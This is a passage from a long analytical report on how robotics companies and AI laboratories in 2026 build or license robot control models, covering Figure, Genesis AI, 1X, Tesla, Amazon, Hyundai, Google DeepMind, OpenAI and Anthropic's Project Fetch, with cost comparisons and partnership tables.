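This independence requires a lot of computing. In September 2026, Figure promised to spend more than $1 billion on data and computing over the next 12 months. It also signed an agreement with the cloud company Nscale for up to 100,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors in Barstow, Texas. Figure has initially committed $3.5 billion and intends to exceed $6 billion. eWeek's *Figure AI Commits $3.5B to Nscale Compute for Its Humanoid Robot Push* cautions that the company isn't spending that sum immediately, and the first processors are planned for the second half of 2027. Nscale is also investing in Figure, so it has a stake in its customer's ability to pay.

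Figure says it has built more than 350 Figure 03 robots and can now produce one an hour (极客公园, *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化*, 2026). By early December its founder, Brett Adcock, was promising robots that could work for hours in unfamiliar homes (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Leader spotlight*, 2026).

### Genesis AI and the case against the humanoid

Genesis AI, a Paris startup founded in 2024, also builds its own robot and model, but its robot isn't human-shaped. Its first robot, Eno, has two arms on a rotating wheeled base and no head. *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Zhou Xian, who doesn't see why a robot needs a head when "it doesn't even have a brain living there". He is partly joking, but a designer can ask whether a robot needs any given human feature. A camera works equally well on a post,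 and a computer fits better in the base. Using wheels also avoids the balancing problem that Figure needed System 0 to solve. Instead of a face, which might help people guess what a robot will do next, Eno has a screen that displays its actions and decisions.

Figure counters that wheeled robots need open floor to drive and turn in, and homes are full of narrow gaps between furniture. Stairs are an even clearer obstacle. Each company's design suits its first market. Robotics and Automation News reported that Genesis will start with factories, logistics companies and laboratories, where floors are flat, then move to hotels and hospitals, and only later to homes and the outdoors. Figure is developing Helix largely for homes. A legged robot can also work in a factory, but its owner pays for an ability to balance that the job may not need.

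Genesis closely copied the human hand for its robot, Eno. Eno's hands match a sensor glove that more than 100 workers around the world wear, along with head cameras, to record training data for the company's model, GENE. With ordinary video, a program has to estimate where each finger is, often while something hides it, and then convert the pose to a robot hand with different proportions. Genesis says its gloves correspond one to one with the robot's hands, so a reading from a person's finger can go straight to the robot's. This is perhaps the purest example of integration in the industry, because Genesis designed the glove, the hand and the model for each other.

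The gloves limit how much data Genesis can collect. Figure's phone app, which requires no gloves, had over 44,000 contributors a week in September. Genesis is in effect betting that an hour of exact finger movements is worth many hours of video. A comparison of the two kinds of data on the same robot would test this, but neither company has published one.

Genesis AI's *Meet Eno* describes GENE as a model that takes a high-level goal (such as keeping a production line stocked), remembers what has happened and plans as conditions change. The company also claims human-level dexterity with millimetre precision.

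Its simulator, Genesis World, lets it test GENE in millions of scenarios before trying them on a robot. The simulator grew out of an academic project that Zhou led with researchers from 18 universities. When Genesis announced its first funding in 2025, it originally planned to generate synthetic data with a physics engine to avoid the cost of real-world data, according to OODA Loop's *Genesis AI launches with 105m seed funding*. By November 2026 the company was emphasising gloves for training and simulation for testing. Its founders are simulation experts, so its decision to pay people to wear gloves suggests that simulated hands and objects were not accurate enough to replace real ones.

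Genesis planned to begin production and deliver Eno to selected customers by the end of 2026. In mid-November it raised $500 million, partly to pay for this. More robot bodies are in development, so GENE will eventually have to work on several. If they all use the same hands, the glove data will still apply.

### 1X, with a person in reserve

1X, a Norwegian-American company, is selling its humanoid, NEO, to households before the robot's model can do all the housework. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. Mielnik (2026) reports in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that 1X planned the first deliveries to American homes for late 2026, with remote operators controlling the robot at first. In late October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра (2026) still described NEO as a robot that works under the control of an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

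NEO's body is designed for a home in which the model will make mistakes. The maker lists the robot as 1.68 metres tall but only 30 kilograms, with a soft polymer body under a machine-washable cover (Mchunu, 2026, *1X NEO Review (2026)*). A light, padded robot does less damage when it bumps into someone. Tendons move the joints, much as they do in a human hand. The hands can sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026) judges in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

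Part of 1X's approach is a world model that generates a video of its humanoid robot, NEO, carrying out an instruction. A second network then infers which movements would produce that video. NEO's human shape helps because the model can learn from videos of people what a task should look like when NEO does it.

Remote operators are one way around the deadlock that Dream Labs described. An operator makes NEO useful on the first day, and each session can also serve as a demonstration for training the model. The method works best for a company that controls the robot, the operators' software and the model's training.

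Remote operation also lets a stranger see inside the customer's home through a camera, a privacy concern that Mielnik raises. Assuming an operator costs $15 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription would pay for 33 hours of the operator's time and leave nothing to cover the robot. 1X therefore needs its model to take over most of the work fairly soon, or its losses will grow with every customer who uses NEO a lot.

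### The price of owning the robot

An integrated startup has to pay for a factory and a model at the same time. Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation* lists robot production and deployment, computing, and data collection as uses for one round of Figure's funding. An independent model maker can leave robot production and deployment to its customers. If robots sell slowly, the integrated company also has money tied up in machines that are becoming outdated. It argues that it can't get the robot it wants from anyone else, and that making its own parts will lower the cost of each robot once it builds enough of them, but 350 robots are still very few for a factory.

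Relying on one robot's data looks like a more basic weakness, as the drawer test with π0.5 suggested. In a separate study of how its models learn from human video, Physical Intelligence found that a model without robot pretraining represented human and robot recordings as unrelated. As the robot data became larger and more varied, the model's representations of the two overlapped more, and its performance on tests of generalisation rose with the overlap. The fullest dataset included other robot bodies. This suggests that a company with many robot bodies would also gain more from videos of people.

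By contrast, Figure's Helix 2.5 gained a great deal from human data without pretraining on data from any robot. A robot shaped like a person may need less robot pretraining to learn from people. Figure's *Project Go-Big* had earlier reported that its robots learned to navigate cluttered spaces from human video alone. The two companies used different robots and tasks, so both could be right.

Figure's choice of training data weakens its case for building the robot and the model together. In February 2026, Adcock said that training data had to match Helix's particular sensors and movements, which ruled out generic human demonstrations, according to TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the iPhone one moment* (2026). Seven months later, Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 on recordings from a phone app. If these recordings can train a Figure robot, they can probably train other humanoids,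 and a rival with enough money could collect its own. Figure's remaining advantage lies in its fine-tuning data and in what its robots record at work.

Human data helps with slow hardware cycles. A company can replace a model on its robots overnight, but a new hand needs design, tooling and testing. New hardware can also make old data less useful. Recordings from before Figure 03 contain nothing from palm cameras or fingertip sensors, so a model can't learn to use those sensors from them. Videos of people don't depend on the robot's design, so Figure can reuse Index for its next robot and repeat only the later training. Robots already in the field remain a problem. Adcock has compared the forthcoming Figure 4 with the first iPhone, which could discourage customers from buying a Figure 03.

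An integrated startup can do least about the risk that another company builds a better model. 极客公园 reports that GPT-6 has already raised some practitioners' expectations, because it can attempt an unfamiliar task, detect its mistakes and correct them. A robot company that rents its model could switch to a better one fairly easily. Figure would have to catch up or fit the outside model into a system it designed around its own model.

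The layered design makes the second option more realistic. Figure said that separating the slow and fast networks in the first Helix let it improve each independently. An outside model could take over System 2's job of interpreting the scene and choosing the next step, while Figure's own networks continued to handle balance and touch, which need faster responses than a large model can give. But Figure trained the first Helix's two networks together, and System 1 learned to use the vectors that System 2 produced, so System 1 would need retraining to work with another model. System 0 could stay as it is, because it needs only joint targets.

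## Large companies that build robots for their own sites

Tesla, Amazon and Hyundai already run the factories or warehouses where their robots are meant to work, so each can be its own first customer. If a new robot jams twice a shift while moving battery cells, an outside buyer would probably send it back. A carmaker testing its own robot can have a nearby worker clear the jam, then find the cause, move the tray five centimetres and try again the next day. The company can start without negotiating a contract or a price, and it keeps every recording.

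A large company can also fund its robot programme for years from its other business. Tesla ended September 2026 with $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026). It spent $2.76 billion on research and development in the quarter ending that month, though this also covered cars and chips. By comparison, Figure promised to spend more than $1 billion on data and computing over a whole year. A carmaker also knows how to buy parts in bulk and run an assembly line, and it employs thousands of people who do the tasks that the robot should learn.

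### Tesla's Optimus

On its July 2026 earnings call, Tesla (2026) said that the team behind its driving software also writes the software for Optimus, its humanoid robot. The cars and the robot each use a single network to turn camera images into controls, with no hand-written rules in between. The hardware overlaps too. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes a computing cluster in Texas, Cortex 2, that trains software for both. In *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, 胡 (2026) reports that Tesla's next chip, AI5, will go into Optimus around April 2027 and have roughly ten times the computing power of its predecessor.

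It is less clear how much of Tesla's driving work carries over to Optimus. A car has to steer, accelerate and brake without touching anything, whereas a robot hand has to move many joints at once while handling objects. The lack of data is a bigger problem. Tesla gets driving data from the cars its customers buy and use, and rivals found this the hardest part of its driving programme to copy. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, concedes that Optimus has no such fleet.

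Tesla plans to train Optimus first on observations of its factory workers and internet videos of people doing industrial and household tasks. A dedicated team adds a small number of high-quality demonstrations for the later stage of training. Tesla gave the robot human proportions and human-like hands largely so that it could learn from people. Robots will then practise in what Tesla calls the Optimus Academy, where reinforcement learning should correct movements learned from people that don't suit a robot's body. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla plans to use 10,000 to 20,000 robots there.

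The Academy would be an enormous source of practice data, but an expensive one, because Tesla has to pay for every robot in it, whereas car owners pay for the cars that collect its driving data. If Tesla changes the design of the robot's hand, it may also have to rebuild those robots or let them keep practising with the old hand.

Tesla's production targets have slipped repeatedly. Musk forecast 10,000 robots for 2025, according to 尝鲜派's *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* (2026), or 5,000, according to techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*. The broker's site longportapp.cn reports a plan for 50,000 in 2026. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) gives the targets for the third version of the robot and its production line.

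| Target | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5,000 to 10,000 robots in 2025 | Musk reportedly gave up the target, mainly because of the hand |
| 50,000 robots in 2026 | Tesla was making several hundred a week in August |
| Version 3 unveiled in February or March 2026 | Tesla postponed it |
| A line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026 | Tesla had installed most of it by October, but needs at least another year to reach full speed |

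At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk gave his latest estimate, saying to expect a useful Optimus, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027 (Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026)).

Musk admitted in January 2026 that no Optimus robot was doing useful factory work. Tesla has since increased production to several hundred robots a week, and The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported in September that output had risen about tenfold in recent months. According to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), which summarises that report, Tesla uses most of the robots for testing, training and collecting data. Those in its factories work in closely supervised areas, and engineers have programmed them for specific tasks. This is close to the older kind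 of automation that Optimus is supposed to replace.

In its October results, Tesla described these robots as its first production-quality humanoids and called the manufacturing process suitable for a commercial product. The robot Tesla will sell still has to pass stricter durability tests. 易 (2026) notes in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla disclosed no figures for output, orders or revenue and left the robot's row in its capacity table blank.

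The hand is the most difficult part of the hardware. Its fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant wear, and unlike skin, they don't heal. Musk also wants to be sure that the whole robot won't wear out after a month of use.

Experience with cars helps less here than one might expect. A carmaker can buy windscreens and wheels from firms that have made them for decades, but Tesla has had to create a supply chain for Optimus or make the parts itself. At the December meeting Musk gave the example of harmonic reducers, the compact gears inside robot joints. A million robots would need 14 million of them, about six times what the world now makes, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026) reports in *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！*

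Funding from a company's other businesses also has limits. Tesla's operating profit fell 56% in the third quarter, to $718 million. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*, reports that the company lowered its planned capital spending for the year from over $25 billion to over $20 billion. Optimus shares that budget with robotaxis, a chip factory and solar panels. Tesla is in no danger of running out of money, but it can move funds from Optimus to cars if it expects a better return there, an option a startup's investors don't have.

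### Amazon's warehouses and the Covariant deal

Amazon has had far more success with robots than Tesla has, mostly with robots that are not general-purpose. In 2012 it bought Kiva Systems, whose wheeled robots carry shelves of goods to the workers who pick from them. By July 2025 Amazon had deployed a million robots. Most of them move things across a flat floor in buildings designed around them, which requires good traffic control but no skill in handling objects. DeepFleet, a model Amazon announced at the same time, improves that traffic control, and Amazon expected it to cut the robots' travel time by a tenth.

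Picking one item out of a crowded bin is hard for robots, and Amazon turned to another company's technology for this task. In August 2024 it licensed the models of Covariant, a startup that made software for warehouse robot arms, and hired three of its founders, Pieter Abbeel, Peter Chen and Rocky Duan, along with about a quarter of its staff. The licence was non-exclusive, so Covariant could keep serving other customers, though it had lost the people who had led its research.

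Amazon paid for an existing model and then brought its development in-house. A licence alone would have left Amazon dependent on a small supplier for improvements, and a new team would have needed years to reach the same point. For other warehouse firms, the deal illustrates a risk of renting a model, since a larger customer can hire away the people who maintain it. Some of them had seen something similar when Amazon stopped selling Kiva's robots to other retailers after buying the company.

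In May 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, an arm with a sense of touch that can push items aside in a fabric bin to make room for another. Amazon said Vulcan could handle about three-quarters of the types of items in its warehouses and would ask a person for help with the rest. Vulcan appeared only eight months after the Covariant deal, so much of the work on it must have begun before the deal. Blue Jay followed in October 2025, using several arms at one station to do work that had previously taken three stations. Amazon ended that project a few months later and moved its technology to other projects.

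### Atlas in Hyundai's plants

Hyundai Motor Group bought control of Boston Dynamics, a robot maker with decades of research on walking machines, in 2021. In January 2026 the two companies showed the production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot. Hyundai plans to start using Atlas in 2028 at its car plant near Savannah, Georgia, for parts sequencing, which means putting parts in the order the assembly line will need them. If Atlas proves safe and reliable, it is due to start assembling components in 2030. Hyundai also plans a factory able to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028, and a training centre where robots learn jobs before they enter a plant.

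Hyundai's schedule is more modest than Tesla's, so it is probably more believable. Sequencing requires a robot to recognise many parts and handle awkward shapes, but a mistake won't necessarily stop the line if someone notices it in time. Hyundai doesn't rely entirely on its own model, because Boston Dynamics works with Google DeepMind on the robot's AI.

A company that owns both the robot and the factory still has to persuade its workers to accept the robot. Hyundai's union in South Korea said in January 2026 that it would not let a single robot into the plants without an agreement. If the union holds to this, Hyundai could be unable to use Atlas in its largest plants even if the robot works.

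### Make or buy

Whether a large company should develop its own model depends first on how many robots will use it. The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real company. Suppose that a model programme costs $500 million a year, however many robots run the model, and that a licence for an equally good model costs $5,000 per robot per year. The two cost the same when

$$N = \frac{\$500{,}000{,}000}{\$5{,}000} = 100{,}000 \text{ robots.}$$

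The company's own model costs $50,000 per robot each year if it has 10,000 robots, which is ten times the licence fee. The cost falls to $500 per robot if it has a million, a tenth of the fee.

The break-even point depends heavily on the licence price. Dream Labs' advertised rate of $3 an hour comes to about $26,000 a year for a robot that runs continuously, and at that price the company would need only about 19,000 robots to break even. The time it takes to develop the software and build up the fleet also matters. Suppose the programme takes two years to produce anything, and the fleet then grows by 50,000 robots a year. The fleet reaches 100,000 in the fourth year, but by then the company has spent $2 billion on its programme, while licences would have cost $750 million. Its total spending doesn't fall below the total cost of licensing until the seventh year.

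Only robots that would run the model count toward the break-even number of 100,000. Amazon has a million robots, but the ones that carry shelves don't need a model for hands. Hyundai's planned factory would need more than three years at full output to build 100,000 robots, which may help explain why Boston Dynamics has a partner for its AI. Tesla would need five weeks at its target of 20,000 robots a week, but almost four years at 500 a week.

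This calculation leaves out control of data and bargaining power, either of which could outweigh the licence fee. Competitors can gain a plant's methods through a supplier's shared model. Once a company has fitted 100,000 robots to one supplier's model and tested them for safety, the supplier can also raise the price. Even a mediocre programme of its own lets the company credibly threaten to leave.

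The third factor is quality, which can favour either building or licensing. If a robot does work worth $40,000 a year, a model that gets 15% more done adds $6,000, more than the entire licence fee. An in-house model that falls that far behind a supplier's therefore costs the company money even if it is free to use. But a team that sees every failure in one plant may produce a better model for that plant than a supplier with customers in twenty industries. Tesla and Amazon are relying on this advantage, and the case is stronger for Amazon because its robots already do a great deal of work to learn from.

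### Targets, captive demand and narrow tasks

Tesla explains its missed targets by saying that every new product starts slowly. Musk told investors in July that Optimus would be the hardest product Tesla had ever tried to make in volume, because everything in it is new, and that output would stay low for a long time before rising. In October he said that reaching full speed would take "a year, maybe longer", as Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*. This is a fair explanation for building too few robots, but it doesn't explain why the hundreds that Tesla builds each week do so little useful work. The unfinished AI and the fragile hands, which a faster assembly line wouldn't fix, are better explanations for that.

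Such problems are easier to overlook when a company is its own customer. An outside customer stops paying for a robot that disappoints. A plant manager inside the company may have to accept the robot because the chief executive wants it there, and the company may charge the cost of the people who supervise it to a research budget. The manager's choice would be evidence of the robot's value only if the plant paid its full price and could spend the same money on a conventional arm or a worker instead.

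The companies can answer that they have good reason to judge their own robots accurately. Amazon ended Blue Jay within months of announcing it, and a business whose profits depend on the cost of handling each parcel has good reason to drop a machine that raises it. Boston Dynamics also has customers outside its parent group. The logistics company DHL agreed in May 2025 to take 1,000 more Stretch robots, which unload boxes from trucks. That order is good evidence that Boston Dynamics can build a robot worth paying for, although Stretch does only one kind of job, so a buyer can infer little from it about Atlas.

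A harder problem for the strategy is that owning the site encourages companies to give robots narrow tasks. A company that can move trays, fence off areas and standardise boxes will often find this cheaper than making the robot more capable. Amazon's shelf-carrying robots are the best example, and they appear to be very profitable. But a robot that has learned one station in one plant may be no better prepared for the next plant, let alone a home. Hyundai accepts narrow work as a first step and plans to give Atlas harder tasks as it succeeds at simpler ones.

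Tesla aims to go straight to a robot that does whatever someone asks. Musk dismisses rivals' demonstrations as scripted or remote-controlled, and promised in October to release a video within a month or two of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed. Lambert thinks Boston Dynamics and the Chinese carmaker XPeng are at least as far along as Tesla. Deliveries to other companies would be a better test than a video, because those customers can send the robots back. Tesla expects these deliveries to begin around the end of 2027, starting with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs.

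## AI laboratories and their partnerships with robot makers

Boston Dynamics and Hyundai turned to an AI laboratory even though Boston Dynamics has spent decades building robots that walk and Hyundai owns the plants where Atlas is meant to work. When Boston Dynamics (2026) announced its partnership with Google DeepMind, Alberto Rodriguez, who directs work on Atlas's behaviour, said the company needed help to create new kinds of VLA for such a complex robot. Few robot makers could afford to build what a laboratory like DeepMind already has: a model that recognises objects and follows instructions, and the computing power and researchers to train a better one.

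An AI laboratory has few robots and nowhere to put them to work. If a humanoid drops a car part because the surface is oily, the camera images and joint readings from that moment exist only on that robot. A robot maker can supply these records, the robots themselves and customers who have jobs for them. The laboratory therefore mostly trades its models for machines and data. Neither Boston Dynamics nor Agile Robots mentioned a payment when it announced its partnership with DeepMind.

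### One model to plan, another to move

Google DeepMind has developed this strategy further than any other laboratory. In March 2025 it introduced two models based on Gemini 2.0, its general-purpose model at the time. Carolina Parada, its head of robotics, described them in *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world*. Gemini Robotics is a VLA, so it outputs movements. Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning") works out where things are and what should happen next, and the robot's existing controllers produce the movements. For example, when shown a coffee mug, it can suggest a two-fingered grasp on the handle and a safe path towards it.

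The ER model can also write code to control a robot. In tests of the whole process, from perception to code, it succeeded two to three times as often as Gemini 2.0. DeepMind ran these tests itself, but the comparison is informative because ER was based on Gemini 2.0. The gap suggests that in 2025 a general-purpose model still gained a lot from extra training for robotics.

DeepMind offers its reasoning and action models to different customers. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) opened version 1.5 of the reasoning model to developers through an API but gave the 1.5 action model only to selected partners. It released the next generation in much the same way in July 2026, and it keeps a waitlist for Gemini Robotics 2. DeepMind probably finds the reasoning model easier to release widely because one version can direct many robots, whereas an action model needs data from each new robot body.

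Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe how a developer uses the newer reasoning model.

1. The developer lists what the robot can do as tools that the model may call. A tool can be a VLA, a navigation program or a web search.
2. The robot streams video and sound to the model, together with the user's request.
3. The model chooses a step and calls the right tool. It plans the next step while the robot is still moving.
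4. It watches the video to judge whether the step has worked, then continues or tries again.

In a demonstration with Boston Dynamics, the four-legged robot Spot fetched a packet of popcorn while ER 2 directed the robot's existing navigation and arm-control software.

Judging whether a step has worked is still difficult. When Hansen and Xu had ER 2 sort video frames into five levels of progress, it was right 57.4% of the time. Guessing would give 20% if the levels were equally common. ER 2 did better at finding the moment when something happens, such as a cup becoming full, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That error is harmless when a robot folds towels, but a robot that fills a 200-millilitre cup in five seconds would pour another 38 millilitres in that time. Much larger models achieved similar results on this test, but ER 2 ran four times as fast, which is a good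 reason to train a separate model for robots.

The new action model, Gemini Robotics 2, controls a humanoid's whole body, whereas earlier versions controlled only the upper half. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a test on Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the Texas company Apptronik. Asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and put it in the bin. With five-fingered hands, it also tied knots and sealed a plastic bag. Parada concedes that the robots need to move faster. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that, by DeepMind's own figures, they were still clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

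A smaller action model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, runs on the robot itself and so avoids network delays. DeepMind can adapt it to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. If that holds for robots in general, DeepMind can take on another robot maker at little extra cost, but a robot maker could also switch cheaply to a rival's model that adapts as easily.

DeepMind introduced its newest action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the laboratory's most capable vision-language-action model and claims better dexterity, reliability and safety. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) adds that it should learn faster.

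### What DeepMind's agreements have produced

DeepMind describes its models as an intelligence layer for any kind of robot, so it competes with Physical Intelligence and Skild. But it works much more closely with a few robot makers than a supplier with a public API would.

| Partner and date | What the agreement covers | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|
| Apptronik, December 2024 | Gemini models for humanoids, trained partly on Apptronik's data | Demonstrations on Apollo 2, and a growing dataset |
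| Boston Dynamics, January 2026 | Joint research on models for Atlas, starting with car manufacturing | Instrument reading and the Spot demonstration, both with the reasoning model |
| Agile Robots, March 2026 | Gemini models on industrial robots, with data from their work used to improve the models | No product announced with the agreement |

Apptronik's partnership is the oldest and closest of the three. Bloomberg's *Humanoid Firm Apptronik Triples Valuation to Over $5.5 Billion* (2026) also lists Google among the leaders of the company's funding round of about $520 million in February 2026. In June, Apptronik's *Welcome to Robot Park* (2026) described how the exchange of data works. Apollo 2 robots practise jobs from logistics, manufacturing and retail in a building of nearly 90,000 square feet in Austin, partly on their own and partly under remote control. Other Apollo 2 robots do the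 same at DeepMind and at two customers, Mercedes-Benz and the logistics company GXO. Recordings from all these robots are used to train Gemini Robotics, which will control Apptronik's commercial robots.

Apptronik designed Apollo 2 mainly to collect data, and its next commercial product will be Apollo 3. After a year and a half, the partnership had produced a better model and many recordings, but not yet the commercial robot. Apptronik's customers have also contributed early, since a recording from a Mercedes-Benz site can improve a Google model before Mercedes-Benz has a finished robot.

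Google once owned Boston Dynamics. Crowe (2026), in *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid*, reported that every Atlas due for delivery in 2026 would go either to Hyundai's robot training centre or to DeepMind. Having the robots on site lets DeepMind test a model on the day it finishes training. The clearest results so far, though, have come from work that doesn't involve Atlas. Boston Dynamics helped DeepMind teach an earlier reasoning model, ER 1.6, to read pressure gauges and other instruments, according to TestingCatalog's *Google DeepMind releases Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*. This skill is useful for robots that inspect industrial sites but doesn't help Atlas handle car parts.

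DeepMind's announcements of July 2026 showed Apollo 2 and Spot at work, but not Atlas. Hyundai has continued testing Atlas, which was training at the group's Georgia plant by the start of October (The Korea Daily, *Atlas Humanoid Robot*, 2026). In November it was on its way to a semiconductor factory for its first real-world tests there (The Korea Daily, *Boston Dynamics Atlas*, 2026). Boston Dynamics develops its own control software and has other AI partners, so good results in these factories wouldn't by themselves show that Gemini was responsible.

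Agile Robots, based in Munich, could offer DeepMind the widest range of workplaces. Agile Robots (2026) says it has installed more than 20,000 robotics systems. Its agreement with DeepMind also describes the exchange most clearly. The two companies will train and deploy robots together, and use data from real operations to improve the models so that they can deploy more robots. But the announcement gives no figure for how many of the installed systems will run Gemini or supply data.

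### OpenAI's first robotics team

OpenAI's approach to robots has changed several times. It began working on them six years before ChatGPT, and a 2016 research plan included a robot that could do basic housework. According to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), OpenAI then released software for reinforcement learning, followed by a robot simulator, intending to train robots in simulation and transfer the skills to real machines. In 2018 this work produced Dactyl, a robot hand that could turn a block to a chosen position. In October 2019 the hand manipulated a Rubik's cube.

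To prepare the policy for a real hand, OpenAI kept varying the simulator's physics, including friction and the weight of objects, much as Figure later did for System 0. The real hand made mistakes but kept going when researchers put a glove on it, tied some of its fingers together and prodded it with a toy giraffe. Dactyl's achievement was in handling the cube, since a separate algorithm worked out which faces to turn.

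OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, later explained that robot data were too limited and that he thought there was a more efficient way to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a human range of abilities. Robots break and collect data slowly, and recordings from one robot hand may be of little use for another, whereas text was already available in enormous quantities. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in the same year. The later success of ChatGPT makes the decision look wise for the company, though it may have slowed progress in robotics.

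### The agreement with Figure

After closing its robotics team, OpenAI returned to the field as an investor. In March 2023 it led a funding round for 1X. In February 2024 it joined a $675 million round for Figure and agreed to develop models for Figure's humanoids. Within weeks, the two companies gave a first demonstration, in which Figure's robot answered questions about the objects on a table, handed a person an apple and tidied some dishes. OpenAI supplied the language and vision processing, and Figure connected it to the robot's body.

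Figure ended its agreement with OpenAI in February 2025 and announced Helix, its own robot model, soon afterwards. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, said publicly that the company ended the agreement because a robot company has to integrate its AI closely with its hardware.

By then OpenAI was already preparing to build its own robots. In November 2024 it had hired Caitlin Kalinowski, a hardware engineer who had worked at Apple and Meta, to lead robotics and consumer hardware. In January 2025 it began advertising robotics jobs again, The Decoder reported, and filed a trademark application that mentions "user-programmable humanoid robots", according to Built In. Before Figure left, it therefore had reason to see its supplier as a future competitor.

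### A second team, for 166 days

OpenAI's second attempt relied much more on real recordings than its first. It began building a data-collection laboratory in San Francisco in February 2025. By early 2026 about 100 people worked there in three shifts, and OpenAI was planning a second site, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI撤销独立机器人团队，将机器人研究并入通用模型体系以加快研发* (2026). The expansion continued after Kalinowski resigned in March 2026 over OpenAI's work with the Pentagon.

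On 31 May 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly introduced its robotics team in a post advertising jobs in hardware, operations and machine learning (Ticong, 2026, *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*). The team had grown out of research on simulating the world with video models. Altman wanted it first to build robots that help skilled workers construct infrastructure, and eventually to give everyone a personal robot. OpenAI then confirmed that it was developing a humanoid, and Altman set 2027 as the target for a first public demonstration. In October he said the robot's brain was harder to create than its body (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Is Building A Humanoid Robot*).

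Four weeks later, OpenAI had disbanded the team. On 13 November, Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI had moved the robotics researchers into its main research group under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware staff went to the Applied organisation under Greg Brockman, the company's president. The decision was so recent that OpenAI still had a booth reserved at a robotics conference in Austin that week, though the booth was empty.

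OpenAI said the change would speed up its work on robots. At the start of 2026, its researchers had expected to build on video models such as Sora, which have to represent some physics to make realistic videos. 宋 describes a plan to use what these models had learned to build policies for robots. General-purpose models then improved faster than OpenAI had expected, and GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly, including in simulated tests where it outscored robot-trained models. If the model that writes code can also control a robot arm, it makes sense for the robotics researchers to work on it. Guanya Shi, who studies robot learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably sees robotics as "no longer a special problem".

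The other explanation is money. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter, and it is preparing for a possible stock-market listing in early 2027. Altman had told staff to give up "side quests", and the company had already dropped Sora to free computing power for its main products.

Computing power is a more plausible reason for merging the teams than salaries, which can't have been the main consideration. A separate robot model needs its own large training runs, and OpenAI can avoid some of them if GPT-6 Astra or a successor does the same work. If the team had 100 engineers at $500,000 a year each, roughly the top salary OpenAI was advertising, and 100 data collectors at $60,000 each, their salaries would come to $56 million a year. That is $14 million a quarter, or about 0.1% of the reported loss. Merging the teams also doesn't save these salaries,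 because OpenAI reassigned the staff, and it was still advertising robotics jobs when the news broke.

The technical and financial explanations are therefore closely related. OpenAI's stated reason fits the known facts better than a retreat from robotics does, but a company under less budget pressure might have continued both lines of research for another year. If OpenAI cancels the humanoid demonstration or closes the data laboratory, the financial explanation will look much stronger.

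People in the industry whom 宋 interviewed thought GPT models were helpful for robots but still far from replacing models made for robots. In *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, the blogger O’Shei (2026) objects that running a frontier model in a distant data centre brings delays and connection failures that a factory can't accept. Such a model may be most useful for planning, which is what DeepMind uses its reasoning model for. But DeepMind still trains a separate action model, so DeepMind and OpenAI now disagree about whether robots need one.

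### Claude and a robot dog

Anthropic has tested how much its model, Claude, helps people control a robot. In Project Fetch, an experiment it published in November 2025, eight employees without expertise in robotics tried to make four-legged robots fetch a beach ball. Anthropic divided them into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. The teams started with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read its sensors, and finally write a program that would make the robot fetch the ball on its own.

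The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and took about half as long on average as the other team, which completed six. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, where much of the documentation is poor and advice conflicts. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball fully autonomously. Each group had only one team, so differences between the people could explain part of the gap.

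In Project Fetch, Claude wrote code and gave advice, and people decided what to run on the robot. This is easier than controlling an arm directly, and it requires no partnership with the robot's manufacturer. It could still matter to robot makers, because much of the cost of a new robot comes from getting software, sensors and motors to work together.

### Why partnerships last or break

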